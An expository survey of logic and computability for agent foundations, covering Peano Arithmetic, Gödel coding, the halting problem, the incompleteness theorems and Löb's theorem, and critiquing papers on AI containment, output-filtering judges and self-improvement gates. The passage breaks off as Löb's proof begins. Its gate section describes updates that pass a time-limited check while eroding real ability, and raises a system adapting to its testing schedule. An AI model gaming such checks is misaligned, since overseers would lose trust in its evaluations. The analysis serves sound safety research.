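# Mathematical logic, provability and computability for agent foundations

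## The logic and computability that the rest depends on

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would reason. Researchers pursue it mainly for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals and conduct are good for people. An agent here is, loosely, a system with a model of the world that picks its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The field has not agreed on a sharper definition, and finding one is part of the work. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, hopes for something comparable to the Church–Turing thesis, which in the 1930s gave the vague idea of mechanical calculation an exact definition.

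Agent foundations uses logic because it models an idealized agent as a computer program. Such an agent has to follow some definite procedure, and a program is the standard mathematical model of one. An agent that wonders what it will do next is therefore asking for the output of its own program. If it can read a rival's source code, predicting the rival means establishing a fact about that code. Building a successor is harder, because the successor may reason better than the agent that designs it. The designer then cannot work through the successor's decisions in advance and needs a general argument that they will be good. These are all claims about what programs do, and the way to be certain of them is to prove them. LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb’s Theorem in MIRI Research*, traces the interest in logic to the self-reference that arises when "an algorithm considers its own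 output as part of the universe".

Most of the early work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The turn to mathematics began in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász met for a week and, as MIRI (2013) reported, worked out a probabilistic logic that avoids many classical paradoxes of self-reference. By April 2013 the institute had its present name and was celebrating its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. At the party, according to Muehlhauser's *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a visiting researcher, Qiaochu Yuan, explained why Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about provability, makes it hard for an AI to trust its successors. MIRI's *Research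 Workshops* lists further meetings on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" up to a ninth in November 2016. The label "Agent Foundations" dates from July 2016, when an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) renamed the agenda to distinguish it from a second one. By MIRI's account, the foundational work was its main research from 2013 to 2018. Its leaders had grown pessimistic about their research directions by 2020, and the institute now campaigns to stop AI development.

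One reader of LaVictoire's notes asked why any of this must be doable in pure logic, when numerical methods often solve particular cases of problems that are intractable in general. LaVictoire replied that theorems are easiest to get for deterministic objects inside formal systems, so one starts there and hopes that the results still hold with randomness and limited computing time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave a further reason. People already use formal logic where they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and a machine about to make a dangerous change to itself might need to do the same. MIRI had a separate reason for assuming that agents have unlimited computing power, which was to find problems that would remain unsolved even on an arbitrarily large computer. Its model was chess. Claude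 Shannon's 1950 procedure for perfect play searches the whole tree of possible games, which no machine can do, but it made clear what practical chess programs approximate. It is uncertain whether the same approach will work for agency, but the correctness of the logic below does not depend on that.

### Theories, proofs and Peano Arithmetic

A formal theory has a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof of a sentence is a finite list of sentences that ends with it, in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* includes mechanical checking in the idea of a formal system, so one can always decide whether a given finite sequence of formulas is a genuine derivation. A short program can check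 a proof, even though finding one can be arbitrarily hard.

The default theory in agent foundations is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. (When people in the field write "formal system", LaVictoire advises, a reader can usually substitute PA, or PA with a few extra axioms.) Its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its vocabulary is 0, the successor symbol S for "plus one", +, ×, = and the ordinary logical words. Two axioms fix the successor: 0 is not the successor of anything, and different numbers have different successors. Four more define addition and multiplication:

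x + 0 = x
x + Sy = S(x + y)
x × 0 = 0
x × Sy = (x × y) + x

To prove that 2 + 1 = 3, write it as SS0 + S0 = SSS0. The second equation turns the left side into S(SS0 + 0), and the first turns that into SSS0. The remaining axioms are those of induction. For every formula φ(x), an axiom states that if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can still check whether a given formula is one of them.

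The notation PA ⊢ φ means that a PA proof of φ exists. Where the theory is obvious, authors shorten it to ⊢ φ.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, take the theory in the language of arithmetic whose only axiom is S0 = 0. It is consistent because the axiom is true in a structure with only one number, but it is unsound because the axiom is false of the natural numbers. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood.

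### Gödel coding

PA has no words for sentences, proofs or programs, only for numbers. Kurt Gödel's device, published in 1931, was to give each string of symbols a number. One scheme assigns a positive number to each symbol and uses these as the exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and = gets 2, then the string "0=0" gets the code

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

Since every number factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from 90. Facts about the string become facts about its code. For example, the string begins and ends with the same symbol, so 2 and 5 appear equally often in the factorization of 90. A proof is a list of strings, so applying the same method to the list of their codes gives the whole proof a single, very large number. The details of the scheme do not matter as long as a program can encode and decode.

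Proof-checking thereby becomes a calculation on numbers, and PA can express and carry out every such calculation. There is a formula PRF(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the code of a PA proof of the sentence with code y, and for any two particular numbers PA proves the correct verdict, yes or no. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. The sentence

∃x PRF(x, ⌜φ⌝)

then expresses in pure arithmetic that φ is provable, and its standard abbreviation is □φ. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that the abbreviation misleads a little, because φ does not occur inside □φ; only its code number does. One practical consequence is that nobody may swap φ for another sentence under the box merely because both happen to be true. They have different codes, and one may have a proof where the other has none.

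The same method lets us use a theory of addition and multiplication to reason about machines, including agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. They point out that some sentence in the language of PA is true if and only if the ball lands in the top chute. To write such a sentence, we encode records of the machine's successive states as numbers, then state in arithmetic that some number encodes a run ending with the ball in the top chute.

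### Why ⊢ φ and □φ must stay apart

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) distinguishes PA ⊢ φ, a claim that people make about PA from outside, from □φ, a sentence that can appear in PA's own proofs. The two often hold together, so a reader can cover a lot of material before the difference matters.

The difference between the box and the turnstile matters in a theory that the textbook sets as an exercise. Let ⊥ stand for a fixed contradiction, and let T be PA with □⊥ added as an axiom, where the box still means provability in PA. T is consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. T proves □⊥ in one line, since it is an axiom. Someone who reads the box as a turnstile would wrongly conclude that PA proves a contradiction.

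Because PA proves that a contradiction implies everything, T also proves □(2 + 2 = 5). This does not conflict with T's proof that 2 + 2 is not 5, because □(2 + 2 = 5) says only that some number codes a PA proof of 2 + 2 = 5. That claim is false, but T cannot refute it. For each particular number, T can prove that it does not code such a proof, but no finite series of these results refutes the claim that some number does. So T too is consistent but unsound, and this time the false theorems are about proofs.

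Most mistakes with the box come from confusing a rule about what PA proves with an implication that PA itself proves. The four cases for PA are as follows.

| Claim | Does it hold for every φ? |
|---|---|
| If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ | Yes. The proof has a code, and PA can check that code by calculation. |
| If PA ⊢ □φ, then PA ⊢ φ | Yes, because PA is sound: if it proves that a proof exists, one does. |
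| PA ⊢ φ → □φ | No. The implication is false when φ is true and has no proof. |
| PA ⊢ □φ → φ | No. By Löb's theorem, only when PA already proves φ. |

The last row is surprising because people who trust PA believe every sentence of the form □φ → φ, but PA cannot prove the sentence for most φ.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no program can do some task requires an exact definition of a program. Alan Turing's definition uses a machine with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a finite table, which specifies the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter. The machine halts when the table has no entry for that combination of state and symbol.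 A function on the natural numbers is computable if some Turing machine, given any n as input, halts with the function's value at n on its tape.

Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, Stephen Kleene's recursive functions and every later proposal define the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis claims that these are all the functions a mechanical procedure could compute. It justifies the usual practice of describing a program in words or in Python instead of writing out a Turing machine's table. Altair thinks it also limits agents, because anyone can effectively make predictions only from a computable world-model.

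Computability is a property of functions, which answer many questions, but beginners often misapply it to a single question. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of a function that is 0 everywhere if Julius Caesar liked cheese and 1 everywhere otherwise. This function is computable because one of two trivial programs computes it, even though we don't know which.

A set is decidable if a program answers yes or no, correctly, for every candidate. It is computably enumerable if a program can list its members, perhaps for ever. Equivalently, some program halts on every member and runs for ever on everything else. The theorems of PA are the standard example of a set that is computably enumerable but not decidable. A program can search for their proofs by putting the symbols in a fixed order and, at stage n, checking whether each string of length at most n made from the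 first n symbols is a proof. Every proof turns up at some stage, so the search for a proof of φ succeeds if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no stage of it shows that it will never end. The sentence □φ is true exactly when this search halts.

A program that could determine in advance whether a search will halt would settle such questions, but no such program exists. Suppose there were a program H that correctly determines whether any given program halts on any given input. List all programs as A₁, A₂, A₃, and so on, and write a new program R. On input n, R uses H to check whether Aₙ halts on n. If it doesn't, R outputs 0. If it does, R runs Aₙ on n and outputs the result plus 1. R halts on every input, and since it is a program, it is on the list, say as A_d. On input d, R must then output its own output plus 1. No number equals itself plus 1, so H cannot exist.

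The contradiction depends on H. If R simply runs Aₙ without first using H, then on its own number it calls itself forever and produces no output, so no contradiction arises.

The theorem rules out a single method that decides halting for all programs, but somebody may still find a proof that a given program halts or that it doesn't. The set of program–input pairs that halt is also computably enumerable. An algorithm can run the first n programs on the first n inputs for n steps, with n increasing, and list every pair that has halted. No algorithm can list exactly the pairs that never halt, because one could then decide the halting problem by running both listings and waiting to see which one a pair appears in.

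### Self-reference in sentences

A sentence can refer to itself by containing a recipe that, when followed, produces that sentence. A full quotation would not work because it could not fit inside the sentence.

The result is the diagonal lemma. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

D is provably equivalent to the statement that D's own code has the property A. For the proof, take any formula with a free variable and put its own code number in place of the variable; call the result the formula's self-application. Computing the code of the self-application is a mechanical job, so PA has a formula for it. Let S(x, x, y) express that y is the code of the self-application of formula number x. Now define

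B(x) = ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)],

which expresses that the self-application of formula number x has property A. B(x) is itself a formula, with some code k. Let D be B(k). Read off what D expresses: the self-application of formula number k has property A. Formula number k is B(x), and its self-application is B(k), which is D. PA can follow this too. As Raatikainen (2025), in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, sets out the last steps, PA proves that y = ⌜B(k)⌝ is the only y for which S(k, k, y) holds. D therefore reduces to ∃y [A(y) ∧ y = ⌜B(k)⌝], and that in turn to A(⌜D⌝).

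The lemma is not paradoxical in itself. Let A(x) be "x is even". The lemma then yields a sentence equivalent to "the code of this sentence is even", which is true and provable under the prime-power coding above, because the first symbol of any string contributes at least one factor of 2. Other choices of A give more troublesome and interesting sentences. "Has no proof in PA" gives the sentence behind Gödel's theorems, and "has a proof in PA" gives a sentence whose status was open until Löb settled it. In every case D contains the number k, which is the code of B(x), rather than its own code. The later arguments use only the provable equivalence that the lemma supplies.

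### Self-reference in programs

Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, does the same for programs. Let Q be any program that takes a program text p and another input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x, running e on x gives the same result as running Q on e and x. So a programmer can write a program as if its own source code were available as a variable.

The proof has the same structure as the last one. For any program text p, let s(p) be the program "on input x, run p on (p, x)". We can write down s(p) mechanically from p. Let d be the program that, on input (p, x), computes s(p) and then runs Q on (s(p), x). The program we want is e = s(d). On input x, e runs d on (d, x), which runs Q on (s(d), x). Since s(d) is e, this is the same as running Q on (e, x).

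A program that prints its own text, known as a quine, makes this concrete. In Python two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, marked %r. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (Inside the template \n stands for a line break, and %% comes out as a single percent sign.) The template plays the part of B(x), and filling it with itself is the step from B(x) to B(k). Printing is only one thing to do with the text once the program has rebuilt it:

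```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program prints 50, the number of characters in its own source, counting the line break between the two lines.

Many textbooks state the theorem in another form: for every computable transformation f of programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. (This follows from taking Q to be "run f(p) on x".) The theorem holds even if f turns any program into one that runs the original and then reverses its answer, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. In that case e runs forever, since any answer it gave would have to equal its own reversal.

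Having its own source code does not let a program predict what it will do. Suppose again that H decides halting. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own source code, uses H to check whether that code halts, then loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. Either output is wrong, which gives a second proof that H does not exist.

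## Stating Gödel's theorems correctly and testing claims that cite them

Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern what formal theories such as PA can prove, but people often cite them on other subjects. Torkel Franzén wrote at the start of his book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) that it was safe to say no other mathematical theorem had aroused as much interest among non-mathematicians. John W. Dawson, a biographer of Gödel, recommended the book as an antidote to spurious appeals to incompleteness in theology, postmodern theory and arguments about whether minds are machines. Papers on AI safety now cite the theorems too, some more carefully than others. Most mistakes come from dropping one of a theorem's hypotheses or changing what its conclusion is about.

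### The first theorem

In the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, the first incompleteness theorem makes three assumptions about a theory F:

- F is effectively axiomatized, which means that a program can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom.
- F is consistent.
- F contains enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is enough. It has PA's axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, plus one stating that every number except 0 is a successor, and it has no induction.

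The conclusion is that F's language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. F need not be explicitly about numbers. Set theory qualifies because one can translate Q into it.

For the proof, let □ stand for provability in F. The diagonal lemma, applied to "has no proof in F", supplies a sentence G such that

F ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose F proves G. That proof has a code, and F proves that the code encodes a proof of G, so F proves □G. But F also proves G → ¬□G, so it proves ¬□G. F is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent. So F does not prove G.

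Suppose F proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, since a consistent F cannot prove both G and ¬G, and F can verify this for each number separately. F has therefore proved a false existence claim, but not a contradiction. For example, let T be PA with the extra axiom that PA proves a contradiction. T is consistent, yet it refutes its own Gödel sentence. It proves that PA is inconsistent, hence that T itself is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every sentence, including T's own G.

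Gödel assumed more than consistency to exclude such cases. It is enough to assume that F is 1-consistent, meaning that F proves no false sentence of the form "some number has property A", where A can be checked by a program. Grigoryan (2026) overlooks the need for a stronger assumption in the lecture *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, where the proof goes from "F proves ¬G" to "G is false", a step that fails for T.

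Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". If F proved R, with a proof coded by n, then F could prove that none of the finitely many numbers below n codes a proof of ¬R, and so refute R. If F proved ¬R, with a proof coded by m, then F could prove that no number up to m codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a larger code than m, as R requires, so F would prove R. In both cases F would prove both R and ¬R, which is a contradiction.

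Adding G to F as an axiom does not complete the theory. The enlarged theory meets the same three conditions, so it has a new Gödel sentence.

### The second theorem

Let Con(F) abbreviate ¬□⊥, the sentence expressing that F proves no contradiction. The second theorem states that F, if consistent, does not prove Con(F). The proof carries out the first half of the previous argument inside F, and it needs three facts about the box:

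1. If F ⊢ φ, then F ⊢ □φ.
2. F ⊢ □φ → □□φ.
3. F ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

Since F proves G → ¬□G, facts 1 and 3 give

F ⊢ □G → □¬□G.

Fact 2 gives F ⊢ □G → □□G. So F proves that if G is provable, then both □G and its negation are provable, and with them a contradiction:

F ⊢ □G → □⊥.

Turning this around gives F ⊢ Con(F) → ¬□G, and by the definition of G,

F ⊢ Con(F) → G.

If F proved Con(F), it would therefore prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

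This theorem needs somewhat more arithmetic than Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the minimum for the standard proofs at primitive recursive arithmetic, which is roughly Q with induction for purely existential formulas. The theorem also depends on how we express provability. Suppose we count a sentence as provable only if it has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of its negation. In a consistent theory, this definition makes exactly the same sentences provable as the ordinary one. But F can prove that ⊥ is not provable in the new sense. F has a proof of ¬⊥, with some code m. F can also prove that no number up to m codes a proof of ⊥, and any proof of ⊥ with a larger code would not count. At least one of the three facts therefore fails for the new predicate, so the argument above does not apply to it.

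### Theories that lack a hypothesis

Each assumption matters, because there are complete theories that lack only one of them.

| Theory | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers with addition only (Presburger arithmetic) | Enough arithmetic | Complete and decidable |
| Real numbers with addition and multiplication (real closed fields) | Enough arithmetic | Complete and decidable |
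| All true sentences in the language of PA | Effective axioms | Complete but undecidable |
| Any inconsistent theory | Consistency | Complete, since it proves everything |

Alfred Tarski's result about the real numbers surprises people, because the real numbers include 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the theory has both addition and multiplication. But no formula in its language separates the natural numbers from the other reals, so the theory cannot express "for every natural number". Whether an equation has real solutions is a different question from whether it has integer ones. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many real solutions but no integer solutions. Tarski's method decides whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients has real solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, showed that no general method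 decides whether such equations have integer solutions. This makes incompleteness more concrete, because it implies that for every 1-consistent, effectively axiomatized theory, some such equation has no integer solutions but the theory cannot prove that it has none.

The third row follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. If a complete theory has effective axioms, a program can decide any sentence by listing the theorems until the sentence or its negation appears. For every program and input, some true arithmetical sentence states whether the program halts on that input. If the set of true arithmetical sentences had effective axioms, we could therefore solve the halting problem.

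### Four questions to ask

A reader can test most claims that cite Gödel by asking four questions.

1. Which theory is the claim about, and does it meet the assumptions?
2. Which sentence does the theory fail to prove? The theorems supply G, R and Con(F). They leave open whether F settles any other question one might care about.
3. Unprovable by whom, or from which axioms? Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches 0. PA cannot prove this, as Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982, but Goodstein's proof uses methods that go beyond PA.
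4. True in what sense, and how do we know? G is true of the natural numbers if F is consistent, since it asserts only that no number codes a certain proof. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is also independent of its theory, standard set theory. But nothing in the independence proof indicates that it is true, or even that it has a truth value.

The claim "every system is incomplete" is false, because Presburger arithmetic is a complete formal system. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to a legal code or a religion, because neither has a precise set of theorems.

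"We cannot know that arithmetic is consistent" fails at the third. PA does not prove Con(PA), but standard set theory does, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it in the 1930s using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. The usual argument that PA is sound also shows that it is consistent. A proof of Con(PA) within PA would not reassure someone who doubts all of these arguments, because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including Con(PA).

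The same question applies to Grigoryan's claim that an AI using a consistent formal system cannot verify that system's consistency from within. The claim is correct for an AI that accepts only what one theory proves. An AI that usually works in PA can prove Con(PA) if it can also search for proofs in set theory.

### Do the theorems show that minds are not machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that human minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. They suppose that a theory F captures all the mathematics that some person could come to accept. They then argue that the person can see that F's Gödel sentence is true, but F cannot prove it, so F does not capture everything the person could accept.

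The argument's weak point is its claim that the person knows G is true. The proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F proves that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. There are good grounds for believing that PA is consistent, but nobody has written down a theory that captures all of a mathematician's reasoning, and such a theory might be far too complicated for anyone to judge its consistency. Grigoryan adds that a machine can also recognize the Gödel sentences of theories weaker than its own, and that human errors make it doubtful that human reasoning is consistent. According to the lecture, almost everyone working in the area rejects Penrose's argument.

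Penrose's strongest version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), does not require anyone to inspect F. It concerns a mathematician who is certain that her methods of proof lead only to truths but doesn't know which theory describes them. She supposes that her methods are those of F. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that her methods are those of F. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true. She has derived this from the assumption that her methods are those of F, which is the kind of reasoning F′ is supposed to capture, but F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. She concludes that her methods are not those of F, whichever theory F is.

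The trouble with this argument is its assumption that she is certain her own methods are sound. Let Kφ mean that her methods establish φ, and let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬KD. If she is certain of her soundness, she accepts KD → D. So if KD held, D would hold, and therefore ¬KD. She concludes ¬KD, which is equivalent to D. But now her methods have established D, so she can also conclude KD, and she has contradicted herself. This derivation does not assume that she is a machine, so Penrose's contradiction is a reason to give up the certainty rather than the idea that she is a machine. David Chalmers raised this objection in a 1995 review of the book.

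Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are questions about the integer solutions of equations that humans could never settle by proof, but his theorems do not determine which is true.

### Rice's theorem and a fifth question

Claims that no one can verify an AI usually rest on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

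The proof uses a supposed decision program to solve the halting problem. We may assume that a program that never halts lacks the property, since otherwise we can use the opposite property. Let q be a program with the property. Given a program A and an input n, write a program B that first runs A on n, ignores the result, and then behaves like q. If A halts on n, B computes the same function as q and so has the property. If A does not halt on n, B never produces output and so lacks the property. Deciding whether B has the property therefore decides whether A halts on n.

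*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) states Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, omitting the condition that the property must concern what the machine computes. That version is false, because "has at most 100 states" is a non-trivial property that one can decide by counting the states.

The theorem suggests a fifth question, which is whether the claim concerns all programs or just one. As with halting, a single program may be easy to verify. For example, a program that prints 0 and stops never prints 1. We also have to ask whether the claim concerns all inputs or just one, because if a fixed program carries out whatever instructions it receives, predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as the halting problem.

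### "No AI can be verified"

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Their containment algorithm would have to check whether running a program on a given input will harm humans, and stop the program if so. To show that no such check exists, they describe a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then harms humans. The program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a correct check for harm would solve the halting problem.

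This is a valid proof about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine could simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. These assumptions are not enough. An interpreter that runs any Turing machine we give it and then discards the result can meet both assumptions, yet it is easy to prove that it never uses the harmful operation. The proof would cover a superintelligence that carried out any program it received, including harmful ones, but that requires a further assumption about how people build it.

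The paper argues against restricting attention to programs that we can verify. Engineers verify the software that schedules trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty would need a general programming language and input from the whole world. This claim about what useful AI requires may be right, but it does not follow from computability theory.

A problem that no algorithm can solve for all programs may still be solvable for particular ones, as happened with one of the paper's examples. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on its tape. No algorithm identifies busy beavers in general, and the paper noted that about 40 five-state machines had resisted every attempt to prove that they run for ever. In 2024 the online collaboration bbchallenge settled the five-state case with a proof checked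 in the proof assistant Coq.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability result but argue that nobody needs to verify arbitrary AI systems. Developers can build systems from parts with proven properties, and in particular systems that always halt. Suppose a computable judge can tell whether any output is acceptable for a given input. Developers can then run the AI, pass its output to the judge, and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. If the AI and the judge always halt, the combined system produces only approved outputs. An ordinary feed-forward neural network halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. An agent that calls a network in a loop might not, so they propose adding a counter that forces it to stop.

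The paper also claims that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, because one can try them all, although L-bit inputs require 2^L trials, which is usually infeasible. It is false if input length is unlimited. For example, a program could take input n, run another program A for n steps, and give a bad output if A has halted by then and a good one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives a bad output would require deciding whether A ever halts. The filter still works here because it judges each output as it comes. Melo and colleagues concede that decidable does not mean tractable or aligned, and they leave aside the problem of finding a judge that captures what people want.

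Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that their restriction leaves a different difficulty. Exhaustive search can certify one finite system, though it may take infeasibly long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list the logical sentences that hold in all finite structures, so none can certify safety across every possible finite configuration. The paper argues that an AI able to modify itself needs this wider guarantee, since its next version could be any of those configurations.

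The paper's main theorem about self-modification concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. For rules meeting certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its safety status. The paper concludes that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. That does not follow, because the theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, and a particular program may still have a safety proof. Call a program safe if it halts on every input with an even number. Let the rule produce a successor that runs the old program and adds 2 to its answer, except that an answer of 0 becomes 1. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can decide the question for every program. But a system that starts by always answering 2 will go on to answer 4, then 6, then 8. Its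 behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that it is safe for ever.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) has a wider gap. It argues from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable, and recommends a diverse population of AI agents that keep one another in check. Undecidability means that no method can correctly sort all agents into aligned and misaligned, but it does not make any particular agent misaligned. The filtered system above, for example, is aligned with its judge by construction. In the paper's experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, and open models showed more varied and changeable opinions than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily models change their stated views, and has no bearing on the mathematical claim.

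### An impossibility result with its limits stated

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. A gate, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, must accept or reject every proposed change. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

They show that this is impossible even with a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the current program, with score 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that can use its own source code. On input 0, q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than p. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

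As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem, since being better than a fixed p is a property of what q computes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also reports a proof that improvement is undecidable in general. The construction also gives an explicit candidate on which the gate fails, and it extends to an apparently easier task. Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, and can read the code that generates the list. The generator can put a candidate first that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. The gate fails either way, because the first candidate is not an improvement if the gate picks it and is the only improvement on the list if the gate does not.

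Randomness does not help. If a gate flips coins but always halts and errs at most a third of the time, a deterministic program can simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code may stop a particular opponent from constructing q, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program.

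They also don't rule out a gate that avoids only one kind of error. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A more useful example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. If its proof system is sound, the machine accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many others. This is because a program can list all the improvements that the system proves, but no program can list all the real ones.

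Both guarantees hold again if the gate runs each program for at most T steps, considers at most B proposals, and allows a limited time for generating each one. It can then try every proposal and pick one that scores higher within T steps, if there is one. The earlier trick fails because q would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so q cannot finish in time and gets a score of 0.

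These guarantees apply to the score within T steps, which can differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which takes two tasks that the system solved slowly and makes it solve one quickly and fail the other. With six tasks, the scores are as follows.

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 |
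| After one update | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts every update by its own measure, but the system loses half of its real ability. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it is an open problem how fast such losses could grow if the system adapted to the testing schedule.

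## Proving Löb's theorem and choosing an explanation of it

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. Does PA prove it? If it does, H is true, and if it doesn't, H is false, and neither answer leads to any obvious contradiction. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955 with a much more general result:

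If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Since PA proves □H → H, it follows that PA proves H.

The theorem is surprising because its hypothesis looks weak. Anyone who trusts PA believes □φ → φ for every φ, even without knowing how to prove φ. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020; first published in 2008) uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, anyone who had a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could turn it into a proof of the conjecture, even though the statement seems to be only about PA's reliability. The theorem also applies to false statements, so PA cannot prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" unless it proves that 1 + 2 = 5.

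The converse is easy, because if PA proves φ, it also proves that any sentence implies φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls this the trivial case.

### The derivability conditions

The proof uses the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions, which are the three facts about the box used to prove Gödel's second theorem. Löb simplified these conditions from a more complicated version that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939.

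- **Necessitation.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **Distributivity.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). To get a proof of ψ, write out the proof of φ → ψ, then the proof of φ, and add ψ as a last line. PA can verify that this always works.
- **Internal necessitation.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. To establish this, one has to carry out the argument for necessitation inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the work at about a dozen tedious pages and leaves it out.

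Necessitation is a rule about what PA proves, whereas the other two conditions are sentences that PA proves.

### The proof, line by line

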